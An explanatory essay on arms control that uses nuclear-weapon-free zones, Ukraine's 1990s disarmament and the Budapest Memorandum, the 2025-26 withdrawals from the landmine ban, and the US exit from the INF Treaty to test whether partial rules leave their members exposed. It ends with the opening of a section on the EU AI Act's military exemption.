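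Evensen also drafted a Treaty for the Establishment of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones in Europe, which extended the idea beyond the Nordic countries. He accepted that some states, possibly including West Germany, could not put their whole territory into a zone at first. He wanted much stricter rules on port visits by nuclear-armed ships but would still have allowed an occasional courtesy call. Partial membership could have let a state near the border keep some nuclear protection while it found out whether the arrangement worked.

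In 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said he would consider including parts of the Kola Peninsula in the zone after all. Denmark and Norway replied that a zone had to be part of a wider European arrangement. By 1985 a Norwegian government committee was also asking for cuts in conventional forces on the Kola Peninsula, in the Baltic region, and in East Germany and Poland. Removing Soviet nuclear weapons from the peninsula would have left the Soviet troops there, so these growing demands reflected a real problem, though they also look like stalling.

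The American government's objection was similar to its objection in 1958. If Denmark and Norway joined, Warsaw Pact planners would know that no nuclear weapons were stored there, and NATO could not use such weapons to resist a conventional attack on the zone. A Danish parliamentary committee added in 1984 that NATO could no longer rely on Denmark's solidarity when planning its strategy. A Finnish analyst quoted by Papers Past that year thought that a formal zone could start a chain reaction that weakened NATO's nuclear strategy elsewhere. Bitzinger concluded in *Nordic nuclear-weapons-free zones* (1987) that proposals for such a zone had made no headway in almost 30 years.

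### The Palme Commission's corridor

In 1982 a 17-member international commission chaired by Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden, proposed a narrower zone along the border between the alliances. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions*, its members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet official and expert on the United States.

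The commission's report, which the United Nations circulated, dealt mainly with battlefield nuclear weapons: artillery shells, mines and short-range rockets that could reach about 150 km. Armies kept many of them close to the border, where an advancing enemy could quickly capture them, so local commanders would press for permission to use them early. The commission wanted to remove all nuclear munitions and their storage sites from a corridor that might extend 150 km on each side of the border. It also proposed banning nuclear exercises there and allowing a limited number of inspections at short notice.

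The proposal took account of the conventional imbalance by making the corridor part of an agreement in which both alliances would cut their forces in Central Europe to equal levels. At the Vienna talks they had already accepted a ceiling of 900,000 troops each, but they still disagreed about how many troops were already there. Linking the corridor to those talks answered NATO's main objection, but it also made the corridor depend on a negotiation that had been stalled for years.

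The commission admitted that either side could bring nuclear weapons back into the corridor in wartime or deliver them from outside by aircraft and long-range missiles. It hoped mainly to build confidence and reduce the pressure to use nuclear weapons early. In a dissenting footnote, Arbatov doubted that even this would work. He wrote that the corridor would be hard to negotiate and might create a false sense of security, and he called for much deeper cuts or a complete ban on tactical and medium-range weapons.

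Sweden asked both alliances for their views in December 1982. In its reply, which Herder (1983) passed to the United Nations in *Letter Dated 2 March 1983 from the Permanent Representative*, East Germany said that a zone of 150 km on each side was too narrow, given the range and speed of existing weapons, and offered its entire territory. The Soviet Union suggested a total width of 310 or 370 miles (about 500 or 600 km). The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear-free zone outlined for Europe by Soviets* pointed out that this would have covered nearly all of both Germanys. The wider zone would have extended equally far on each side, but it would have removed NATO's nuclear weapons from almost all of West Germany while leaving those in the Soviet Union in place.

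British ministers repeatedly rejected the corridor. Belstead argued in November 1982 that a hostile state could put its weapons outside the zone and aim them at it. In December 1986 another minister, Timothy Renton, told Parliament that "where the weapons are targeted matters far more than where they are based". In the same exchange, recorded in Hansard, another MP added that Soviet missiles east of the Urals could hit anywhere in Europe. The American-Soviet INF Treaty of 1987 banned missiles of that class, but the Soviet Union still had longer-range ones.

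Renton's argument gave good reason to doubt that the corridor would protect its inhabitants from nuclear attack, but little reason to believe that it would expose them to invasion, since NATO also had aircraft and missiles outside the corridor that could strike an advancing army. If a weapon's location mattered as little as Renton suggested, moving some of NATO's weapons back 150 km should not have mattered much either.

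NATO's better argument was that the weapons would be hard to return during a crisis. The Heritage Foundation expected NATO leaders to hesitate before moving even conventional reinforcements forward, for fear of making matters worse. They would probably have been even more reluctant to send nuclear shells to the border. A Soviet government that worried less about public opinion and allies might have acted sooner. But keeping the weapons at the border carried the risks of capture and early use that had led the commission to propose the corridor.

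In March 1988 an MP asked about a Warsaw Pact proposal for a corridor 300 km wide from which both sides would withdraw offensive weapons of all types. On paper, this partly met the objection about Soviet tanks. The government's answer, in Hansard (1988), repeated that weapons outside the corridor could still reach it and that mobile ones could easily return, but did not discuss conventional forces.

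Britain was still opposed in June 1989. Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, said in a written answer in Hansard that small, mobile weapons would make verification difficult or impossible, and that moving them back in at a time of tension would increase the risk of war. He added that a zone would undermine forward defence, NATO's plan to stop an attack close to the border instead of retreating across West Germany. The corridor was still only a proposal when East Germany opened the Berlin Wall five months later.

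## Nuclear-free zones in force and Ukraine's disarmament

Treaties have created nuclear-weapon-free zones in Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Their members have lived beside nuclear-armed outsiders for years, so their record, unlike the European proposals, can be used to test whether rules that bind only some states leave those states exposed. Ukraine is a harder case for defenders of disarmament. It belonged to no such zone, but it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia has since invaded it twice.

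### What the nuclear powers promise

A zone treaty binds the states of one region, which agree not to make, acquire, test or host nuclear weapons. The states most able to threaten them are not parties to it, so each treaty has a protocol, a short separate agreement open to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These are the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which nearly all other countries renounce nuclear weapons.

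A nuclear power that ratifies the protocol promises to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. The United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties* calls this a negative security assurance. The promise is narrow, because that power could still invade a member with tanks and aircraft without breaking it, although doing so would normally violate the United Nations Charter. The protocol does not oblige anyone to help a member that is attacked, and it is not open to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, which also have nuclear weapons.

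### Latin America and the Caribbean

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967, has 33 members. Outside nuclear powers make their promises to the zone in a separate protocol, which Britain ratified in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979 (Dutch Treaty Database, *Additional Protocol II to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). No other nuclear-free zone has ratifications from all five powers. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocols for Africa, the South Pacific and Central Asia (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order*, 2026).

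Even these promises have exceptions. According to the International Peace Institute's *Tables of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones* (2010), the American promise would lapse if a member attacked the United States with the support of a nuclear-armed ally. In 2026 OPANAL, the agency that oversees the treaty, again asked four governments to revise or withdraw declarations it considers contrary to the treaty.

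For its first quarter of a century, the zone also bound only some of the states in its own region. The treaty took effect for each country separately. Argentina did not ratify it until 1994, and Brazil, which had ratified early, attached conditions that kept the treaty from binding it until the same year. Both enriched uranium in the 1980s outside international inspection. Smaller neighbours such as Uruguay and Paraguay had thus renounced nuclear weapons while the two largest states in South America remained free to build them. Argentina and Brazil eventually agreed to inspect each other's facilities. The smaller states came to no evident harm, though they were fortunate that neither country built a bomb.

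### Southeast Asia

Ten countries signed the Treaty of Bangkok on 15 December 1995, and it came into force in March 1997. Seven of them already belonged to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and the other three (Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia) had joined by 1999. No nuclear power had signed the treaty's protocol by April 2026, when Samuel and colleagues published their report.

The main obstacle is that the zone covers members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast, as well as their land. NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear Weapon Free Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty* explains that a power signing the protocol would promise not to use nuclear weapons anywhere in this area, as well as making the usual promise not to use them against members. ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* lists three objections: the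 boundaries in the South China Sea are unclear, the treaty might restrict the passage of nuclear-powered ships, and a signatory could not fire nuclear weapons from inside the zone at targets outside it. This last restriction would make the zone less useful for patrols by nuclear-armed submarines.

Diplomacy made the problem worse. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that ASEAN had not consulted the nuclear powers closely enough while drafting the treaty, and that serious talks began only in 2012. A different country leads the talks each year. Russia, France and Britain wanted to attach reservations, but ASEAN refused.

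For years ASEAN also wanted all five powers to sign together. In July 2023 it agreed to explore letting any of them sign alone if they made no reservations. China then offered to go first. In July 2025, TRT World's *China to sign treaty on Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone* quoted Malaysia's foreign minister as saying that China would sign once the documents were ready. Malaysian state media said that Russia had agreed too and that the United States was still reviewing it. In May 2026 GMA News reported that ASEAN leaders were still inviting signatures, and ASEAN was still pursuing the protocol that September.

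### Attacks on zone members

Zone members have suffered invasions and other attacks. American forces invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, and in January 2026 they struck Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. All three countries belonged to the Latin American zone, and the United States had ratified its protocol. It used only conventional forces, so it did not break its promise about nuclear weapons. In Southeast Asia in 2012, China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines also claims. Thailand and Cambodia, both members of the Bangkok treaty, fought each other in 2025.

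Panama and Grenada had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, with or without the treaty, though a nuclear-armed Panama might well have deterred the United States. Most states that joined a zone neither had nuclear weapons nor planned to get them. For these states, the first step of the exposure claim, that the rule lowers members' capability, is therefore false.

Libya is a harder case. It had bought centrifuges and a warhead design on the black market before it abandoned its weapons programme in 2003. It then joined the African zone, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. But Libya was probably still years from a working bomb in 2003, and it gave up the programme in a deal with the United States and Britain, not because of the zone.

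Nuclear weapons also did not always prevent attacks on the states that had them. In 1982 Argentina, which had not yet joined the zone, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, apparently confident that Britain would not respond with nuclear weapons. Britain recaptured the islands with conventional forces.

The contrast between Tlatelolco and Bangkok is little evidence about the protocols' value. Southeast Asia has had no legally binding assurances for three decades and has not suffered a nuclear attack, but neither has any other region since 1945. Samuel and colleagues argue that the zones' more immediate benefit is that neighbours stop fearing one another's nuclear plans. Their evidence comes largely from consultations with officials who run or represent the zones and have some reason to think well of them. Still, the argument fits the history of Argentina and Brazil.

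### The arsenal Ukraine inherited

Unlike most zone members, Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its soil. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, after Russia's and the United States'. Its 176 intercontinental missiles carried 1,240 warheads, with six on each of 130 SS-19s and ten on each of 46 SS-24s. Cruise missiles for about 44 heavy bombers brought the number of strategic warheads to roughly 1,900. Ukraine also had several thousand shorter-range weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992.

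Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its territory but could not fire the missiles, because Moscow kept the launch codes and the command system. Under a December 1991 agreement, Russia's president was supposed to obtain the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before using any of the former Soviet weapons. This gave Ukraine a political right to object to a launch.

In the summer of 1993, *Foreign Affairs* published two opposing articles on whether Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that they were the only reliable protection against Russia, because Ukraine could not match a nuclear-armed neighbour with conventional forces and no Western country would promise to fight for it. He also thought that Ukraine would probably keep the weapons whatever Washington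 wanted, so the United States should help it keep them safely.

Steven Miller of Harvard replied in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that possessing the weapons would not automatically produce stable deterrence. Ukraine would need a force that could survive a Russian first strike, with secure communications and warning systems, and might never be able to afford one. Russia would have a motive to attack before the force was ready. The weapons would also antagonise the Western governments whose help Ukraine needed, and would be of little use in its most likely disputes with Russia.

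### The cost of keeping it

The two men disagreed partly about what Ukraine could have achieved with time and money. To make the inherited weapons its own deterrent, Ukraine would have had to replace or defeat the Russian controls, which Western analysts generally thought would take a year or more. It would also have had to retarget missiles designed to reach North America. The cruise missiles were better suited to targets in Russia, but the bombers that carried them were vulnerable on their airfields.

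Warheads need regular maintenance, and the factories and specialists that provided it were in Russia. Ukraine had nuclear physicists and a large missile industry that had produced the SS-24, but it had no complete industry for making fissile material and warheads, and no test site. It would have had to build much of this during an economic collapse in which prices rose about a hundredfold in 1993 alone. Throughout, it would still have depended on Russia for gas and reactor fuel.

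*Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), by Mariana Budjeryn, uses Ukrainian and American archives to reconstruct how Ukraine's leaders saw the choice to disarm. Budjeryn argues that they claimed the weapons mainly as the rightful property of a successor state equal to Russia, wanted compensation and security in return for giving them up, and had no developed strategy for using them as a deterrent. On this account, Ukraine could have become a nuclear power, but only at great expense and as an outcast from the Western order it hoped to join.

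That evidence weakens the common claim that Ukraine gave away a working deterrent, but it does not show that Ukraine lost nothing by disarming. Ukraine gave up missiles, bombers, nuclear material and an option that might have become a deterrent by 2014, had it survived the dangerous years in between. It also lost conventional weapons. Around 2000 it transferred 11 heavy bombers and more than 500 cruise missiles to Russia to settle gas debts, and Russia later fired missiles of the same type at Ukrainian cities.

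### The Budapest Memorandum

In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel and American aid. The last warheads left in 1996. Ukraine had also wanted a security guarantee, but Euromaidan Press (2014) recounts that the one it sought would have amounted to an alliance, which none of the powers was prepared to offer. The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States and the British prime minister instead signed a memorandum in Budapest on 5 December 1994.

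The text, *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), has six short paragraphs. Under them, Russia, Britain and the United States undertook to:

1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the United Nations Charter;
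3. refrain from economic coercion intended to subordinate Ukraine to their interests;
4. seek immediate action by the United Nations Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
5. not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear power;
6. consult, together with Ukraine, if a question arose about these commitments.

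The memorandum's first five paragraphs reaffirm promises the powers had already made elsewhere, such as in the United Nations Charter. It does not require Britain or the United States to send troops, supply weapons or impose sanctions if Russia invades. Even the duty to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, applies only if nuclear weapons are involved. The English title uses the word "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use a word usually translated as "guarantees". All three versions are equally valid, which may have encouraged Ukrainians to expect more, but the numbered paragraphs contain the same promises in each language.

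In February 2014 Russian troops seized Crimea. Russia annexed it in March, then backed and joined a war in eastern Ukraine. On 24 February 2022 it invaded on a much larger scale, and by the end of that year it held nearly a fifth of the country. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed in 2016 that the memorandum contained only a promise not to use nuclear weapons, but its first two paragraphs contradict this.

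Britain and the United States did what the memorandum required of them. They met Ukraine for consultations in Paris in March 2014, which Russia refused to join. Their later military aid and sanctions went beyond their obligations. The assurances failed because Russia broke its promise and no other state had promised to stop it. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014, seven months after losing Crimea.

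### From disarmed to occupied

Mearsheimer was right that Russia might attack and that no one would fight for Ukraine, but wrong that the country would keep the nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether keeping them would have prevented the invasions, and the answer may differ for 2014 and 2022.

Crimea resembled the limited disputes in which Miller expected nuclear weapons to be of little use. Soldiers without insignia took the peninsula in a few weeks with little shooting, and Ukraine's new government chose not to fight for it even with conventional forces. A threat to destroy Russian cities over Crimea would have been hard to believe, because carrying it out would have invited the destruction of Kyiv. Russia's own nuclear arsenal did not stop Ukrainian troops from occupying part of its Kursk region in 2024.

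The 2022 attack was different because Russian columns advanced on Kyiv to remove the government. Nuclear threats are most credible when a state's survival is at stake, and no invader has yet conquered a nuclear-armed country. If Ukraine had had a secure nuclear force by then, Russia would probably not have tried to overthrow its government. Fear of Russia's nuclear weapons also helped keep NATO troops out of the war.

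But disarmament alone does not explain Russia's invasions of Ukraine. Kazakhstan and Belarus also inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, gave them up and received similar assurances in Budapest, and Russia has invaded neither. Kazakhstan now belongs to the Central Asian nuclear-free zone, which borders Russia and China. Georgia had no such arsenal to give up, and Russia invaded it in 2008. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are much smaller than Ukraine and have no nuclear weapons, but they joined NATO in 2004 and Russia has not attacked them.

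Critics can answer that Kazakhstan and Belarus stayed safe by remaining Russia's military allies. Belarus let Russian troops use its territory to invade Ukraine in 2022. The Baltic states depend on extended deterrence, the American threat to retaliate on an ally's behalf, which ultimately rests on nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that Ukraine was in danger because it resisted a stronger neighbour without its own deterrent or an ally committed to defend it.

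Ukraine could not rebuild a nuclear arsenal after 2014 either. The NPT allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, and the loss of Crimea would have given Ukraine a strong case for withdrawing. But Ukraine had sent its last highly enriched uranium to Russia in 2012, and a new weapons programme would have taken years, with a Russian army already on its territory and watching.

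## Leaving the landmine and missile treaties because rivals were outside them

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia had never joined the treaty, and its invasion of Ukraine persuaded them to leave. In 2019, the United States left a missile treaty that bound Russia but not China. All six governments acted on some version of the claim that rules binding only some states leave those states exposed. Whether they were right depends on how useful the banned weapons are and how quickly a former member can get them back.

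### What the Ottawa Convention bans

The landmine convention opened for signature in December 1997 and came into force in March 1999. UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* bars members from ever using, making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it.

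The landmine treaty bans mines that explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes near. It still allows anti-vehicle mines. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* points out that it also allows Claymores, which spray fragments in one direction, if a soldier fires them by wire.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the treaty banning antipersonnel mines has 162 members. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that 35 states are outside it, including Russia, China, the United States, India, Israel and North Korea.

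Not all states outside the mine ban ignored it. The United States refused to join because it wanted mines for the defence of South Korea. But Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that for years it made no new mines, used them only once (in Afghanistan in 2002) and supplied them only to Ukraine. This restraint was a policy rather than a treaty obligation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed it in December 2025.

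A member can leave on six months' notice if it explains its reasons in full. But if it is fighting a war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They argued in *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Finland announced the same decision in April. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) lists when the five states filed their notices, and each withdrawal took effect six months later.

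| State | Notice | Withdrawal | Plans for anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None when it decided to leave |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Tens of thousands |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | About 1 million |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million |

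Poland's figure, from The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), is by far the largest. Estonia left even though it did not want anti-personnel mines. On the day of the joint statement, its defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the commander of the Estonian forces saw no need for them. Estonia wanted to act in solidarity with its neighbours, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommend withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention* (2025).

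In October 2026, Finland set out its plan to buy landmines. According to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*, the army wants both pressure-activated and tripwire mines. It hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and start production in Finland by 2028. The order would roughly replace the stock Finland destroyed after it joined the convention in 2012.

The five states left the landmine convention because they had come to think a Russian attack more likely. Russia's absence from the convention cannot by itself explain the withdrawals, because Russia was already outside when the five joined. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, adds a legal motive. The five governments had seen that Ukraine could not lawfully leave during a war, so they left while still at peace. The rule against leaving during a war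 was meant to hold members to the ban when it mattered most, but it gave these states a reason to leave early. An AI agreement with the same rule could have the same effect.

Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, told the Russian state news agency TASS that the withdrawals would further damage European security. He accused the five states of using "an alleged Russian threat" to justify militarisation (*Five states' withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to weaken European security*, 2026).

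### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine ratified the landmine convention in 2005. In July 2025 it announced that it would suspend the convention until its war with Russia ended. The convention does not mention suspension, so Ukraine relied on general international law, arguing that circumstances had changed in a way nobody could have foreseen when it joined. A state can suspend a treaty on that ground only if the change has radically transformed its obligations. Delval and Rogers find Ukraine's argument hard to sustain, because the convention exists to restrain armies at war.

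The Ukrainian foreign ministry also invokes the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. Its spokesman says the aim is to protect people from Russian occupation, not to respond in kind to Russia's violations (LB.ua, *МЗС пояснило відмову від зобовязань України за Оттавською конвенцією*, 2026). But the right of self-defence does not normally exempt a state from the rules on which weapons it may use. The other members of the Ottawa Convention concluded in December 2025 that it does not allow suspension, and Human Rights Watch regards Ukraine as still fully bound.

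Ukraine has continued to use mines despite the convention, including some from the United States and others it made itself, such as 3D-printed ones that drones can drop. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that Ukraine also still had about 4.3 million Soviet-era mines, which it should have destroyed long before. The convention has therefore hurt Ukraine's legal standing more than its arsenal. Finland, by contrast, complied and gave up its stock. A member's exposure depends partly on how faithfully it complies, as critics of arms control have long complained.

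### How much mines slow an attacker

Supporters of withdrawing from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention argue that it leaves its members "strategically exposed" to neighbours that face no such limits. The European Leadership Network's *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* describes this argument but rejects it, mainly on the ground that the mines have little military value.

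The best-known study of that question is *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), which the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer. Blagden reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines of all types to defend Kuwait. American planners expected one infantry division to take 18 hours to get through the Iraqi positions in 1991, but it took two hours. An Indian general estimated that well-trained troops breaching minefields in the India-Pakistan wars lost only 1 to 3% of their men. In Korea and in the Iran-Iraq war, infantry walked through the mines and accepted the losses.

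The mines also endangered the armies that laid them. Tollefsen and Evans (2025), in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare*, describe an 11 km barrier that Australian forces laid in South Vietnam. Mines of the type used there killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250 between 1967 and 1971, around a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war.

The Red Cross was not a neutral sponsor, since it had called for a ban in 1994, two years before the study appeared. A group of military experts unanimously endorsed Blagden's conclusions in 1996, but a panel the Red Cross had convened in January 1994 unanimously held that mines were a legitimate weapon with no known alternative. The verdict evidently depended a great deal on which experts were chosen. Blagden's history is more useful than either vote, although a weapon that does not decide a war can still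 save a defender time and lives.

The war in Ukraine has undermined one of the review's judgements. Armies traditionally lay anti-personnel mines among anti-vehicle mines to stop enemy engineers from clearing them by hand. Blagden thought engineers were unlikely to attempt this in modern armoured warfare, because tanks with ploughs and explosive hoses would clear the mines instead. In the summer of 2023, however, mine-clearing vehicles were so vulnerable to Russian drones and artillery that Ukrainian engineers often cleared lanes on foot. Blagden also cites a 1994 American study, which concluded that anti-personnel mines would be highly useful only under demanding assumptions. One of these was that the attacker's infantry would leave its vehicles and assault on foot, as it often did in Ukraine.

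That summer's offensive is the strongest recent evidence that mines in general are militarily effective. Garcia and Colley (2024), writing for the US Army, conclude that Ukraine's failure to breach Russian minefields stalled the offensive, which advanced only about 16 km in three months. CSIS's *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine* gives an average advance of 90 metres a day on the southern front at the offensive's peak. Russia had deepened some minefields from 120 metres to 500. According to research summarised in Al Jazeera's *Ukraine’s long arm disrupts Crimea, its patience breaches Russian defences* (2023), this was too deep for the available clearing equipment.

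These studies describe anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines together, along with the trenches, artillery and helicopters that covered them, but the convention bans only anti-personnel mines. Tollefsen and Evans, who work for the Red Cross, cite Russian and Norwegian analyses of the war's first 1,000 days that offer no significant evidence that those mines gave a measurable advantage. They also admit that reports rarely distinguish the two types, so the lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has measured the effect separately. Anti-personnel mines probably made clearing anti-vehicle mines slower and bloodier, but no published figure shows by how much.

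Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), says Russia's mass use of anti-personnel mines has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine's 2023 offensive partly supports this, because minefields helped Russia keep land it had already occupied. But Russia would have laid them whether or not Ukraine belonged to the treaty. To show that membership exposed Ukraine, its government would need evidence that Ukrainian forces lost ground because they lacked anti-personnel mines. The February 2022 invasion is a poor example, because Russia attacked mainly in armoured columns, and anti-vehicle mines were legal and more useful against those.

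### The defence ministries' case

The ministers' joint statement of March 2025 contains no estimate of how much anti-personnel mines would add to their countries' defences. Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania, Finland pivot to landmine production, potentially supplying to Ukraine, Reuters reports* describes an interview in which Heikki Autto, who chaired the Finnish parliament's defence committee, called the mines "highly effective and very cost-efficient". They would be cheap, at about €100 each under Finland's plan.

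The Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 km deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus. Delval and Rogers make a fuller case for mines there, arguing that in wartime they could push an attacker into areas covered by artillery and drones, and that publicly preparing to lay them might also help deter an attack. This is plausible for wooded or marshy borders with few roads, though Tollefsen and Evans reply that marshland already slows an army and that mines can drift or fail in it. The Estonian commander saw no need for mines on one of those borders, so the military case was not obvious even to the armies concerned.

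The harm mines do is better documented. Mines and other explosives left over from fighting killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known. About half of all the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the convention banning anti-personnel mines. The total includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, so it overstates the toll of anti-personnel mines alone.

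A country that mines its border in self-defence puts its own people at risk, so the ministries promise careful use. The Baltic plan is to use anti-personnel mines only once fighting starts, and Finland says it would record where they are and remove them afterwards. Blagden found that armies rarely managed this in battle. India and Pakistan did clear their mines almost immediately after each war, but those wars were short and both armies were disciplined. A long war against Russia would make careful use and clearance much harder.

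### How long a member stays exposed

Finland's government announced its decision to leave the landmine treaty in April 2025, gave notice in July and was free to make mines in January 2026. If production starts at the beginning of 2028, the first Finnish mines will appear about two years and nine months after the decision, with the notice period accounting for only six of those months. European Pravda's *Финляндия планирует сделку о покупке миллиона противопехотных мин* (2026) reports that the army had not yet signed any contracts and does not expect the full order until the 2030s, at least four years and eight months after the decision.

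Laying the mines could be much quicker. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has said the country could mine its eastern border within 48 hours of a threat. That assumes the mines are already in stock and troops know how to lay them. Finland plans to train with inert devices, so its troops could train while the factories are getting ready, without adding to the delay.

Some of Finland's delay is by choice, because it wants its own industry and is not at war. In July 2025 Finland and Lithuania planned to start production in 2026, so the Finnish schedule has slipped by about two years without apparent alarm. A government in more of a hurry could buy mines abroad, although many of Finland's defence partners are still members of the convention and cannot sell to it. The United States delivered its first anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in the month it announced the transfer. A country with such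 a willing supplier could have some mines soon after its six months' notice ended.

In the worst case, war begins before the notice period ends, and the member cannot lawfully withdraw, however quickly it could obtain mines. It could break the rules, as Ukraine did, but a country that had destroyed its stock would start with no mines. Finland was exposed to this risk for more than a decade, with no alliance to protect it until it joined NATO in April 2023. Russia did not attack, but that is weak evidence about the value of mines, since Finland also had a large reserve army, strong artillery and anti-vehicle mines, and Moscow may never have intended to invade.

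### The INF Treaty and China

The United States faced a different version of the problem with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which it signed with the Soviet Union in December 1987. The treaty banned both countries from having ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles. The treaty did not limit missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft.

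China was not bound by the treaty and built missiles that it banned. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who led American forces in the Pacific, told senators that China's rocket force had more than 2,000 missiles and that about 95% of them would have violated the treaty had China been a member. The figure partly reflects geography, because Taiwan, Japan and the American bases on Guam are all within 5,500 km of the Chinese mainland and China could threaten them from its own territory. American forces had to rely on ships and aircraft, which could carry similar missiles but cost far more than a truck and were easier to find.

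Washington's formal reason for leaving the missile treaty was an alleged Russian violation. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and by 2017 American officials said Russia had deployed it. NATO governments backed the charge, which Russia denied. The Trump administration gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August. When Trump first announced the plan in October 2018, he said it was unacceptable for the United States to obey the treaty while Russia and China built the missiles it banned.

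Russia's violation probably mattered more than China's missiles to the decision to leave. China had been building up its missiles for two decades while the United States stayed in the treaty. The violation gave the United States a legal case for leaving and kept its European allies on its side, which a complaint about China alone would not have done. China probably mattered more to what the United States wanted to do afterwards. The day after the treaty ended, the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put intermediate-range missiles in Asia, preferably within months.

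The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile only 16 days after it left the INF Treaty in August 2019, because it could adapt an existing naval weapon. Its army did not bring a launcher for such missiles to Asia until April 2024, when one arrived in the Philippines for an exercise. After the test, the army had still needed a finished system and an ally willing to host it.

During the three decades the missile treaty was in force, China never attacked an American base or treaty ally with the kinds of missiles the treaty barred the United States from having. The treaty did make American plans for defending Taiwan harder and more expensive, but the United States still had its ships, aircraft and nuclear weapons. The American withdrawal also freed Russia from whatever restraint the treaty still imposed. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the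 Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

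## European AI law and its exemption for defence

The European Union's AI Act, the main AI law that applies to a single bloc, exempts military uses of AI, whereas the Ottawa Convention and the INF Treaty restricted the weapons armies could have. If the Act makes Europe easier to coerce, it must do so indirectly, by holding back the civilian companies whose models European armies might later use.

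### What the Act requires

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever the company is based. It also covers organisations in the Union that use AI systems, and foreign organisations if people in the Union use their systems' output. OpenAI therefore has the same duties in Paris as the French developer Mistral. The Act may still burden Mistral more, because Mistral needs its home market from the start, while an American laboratory can launch elsewhere first and come to Europe later.

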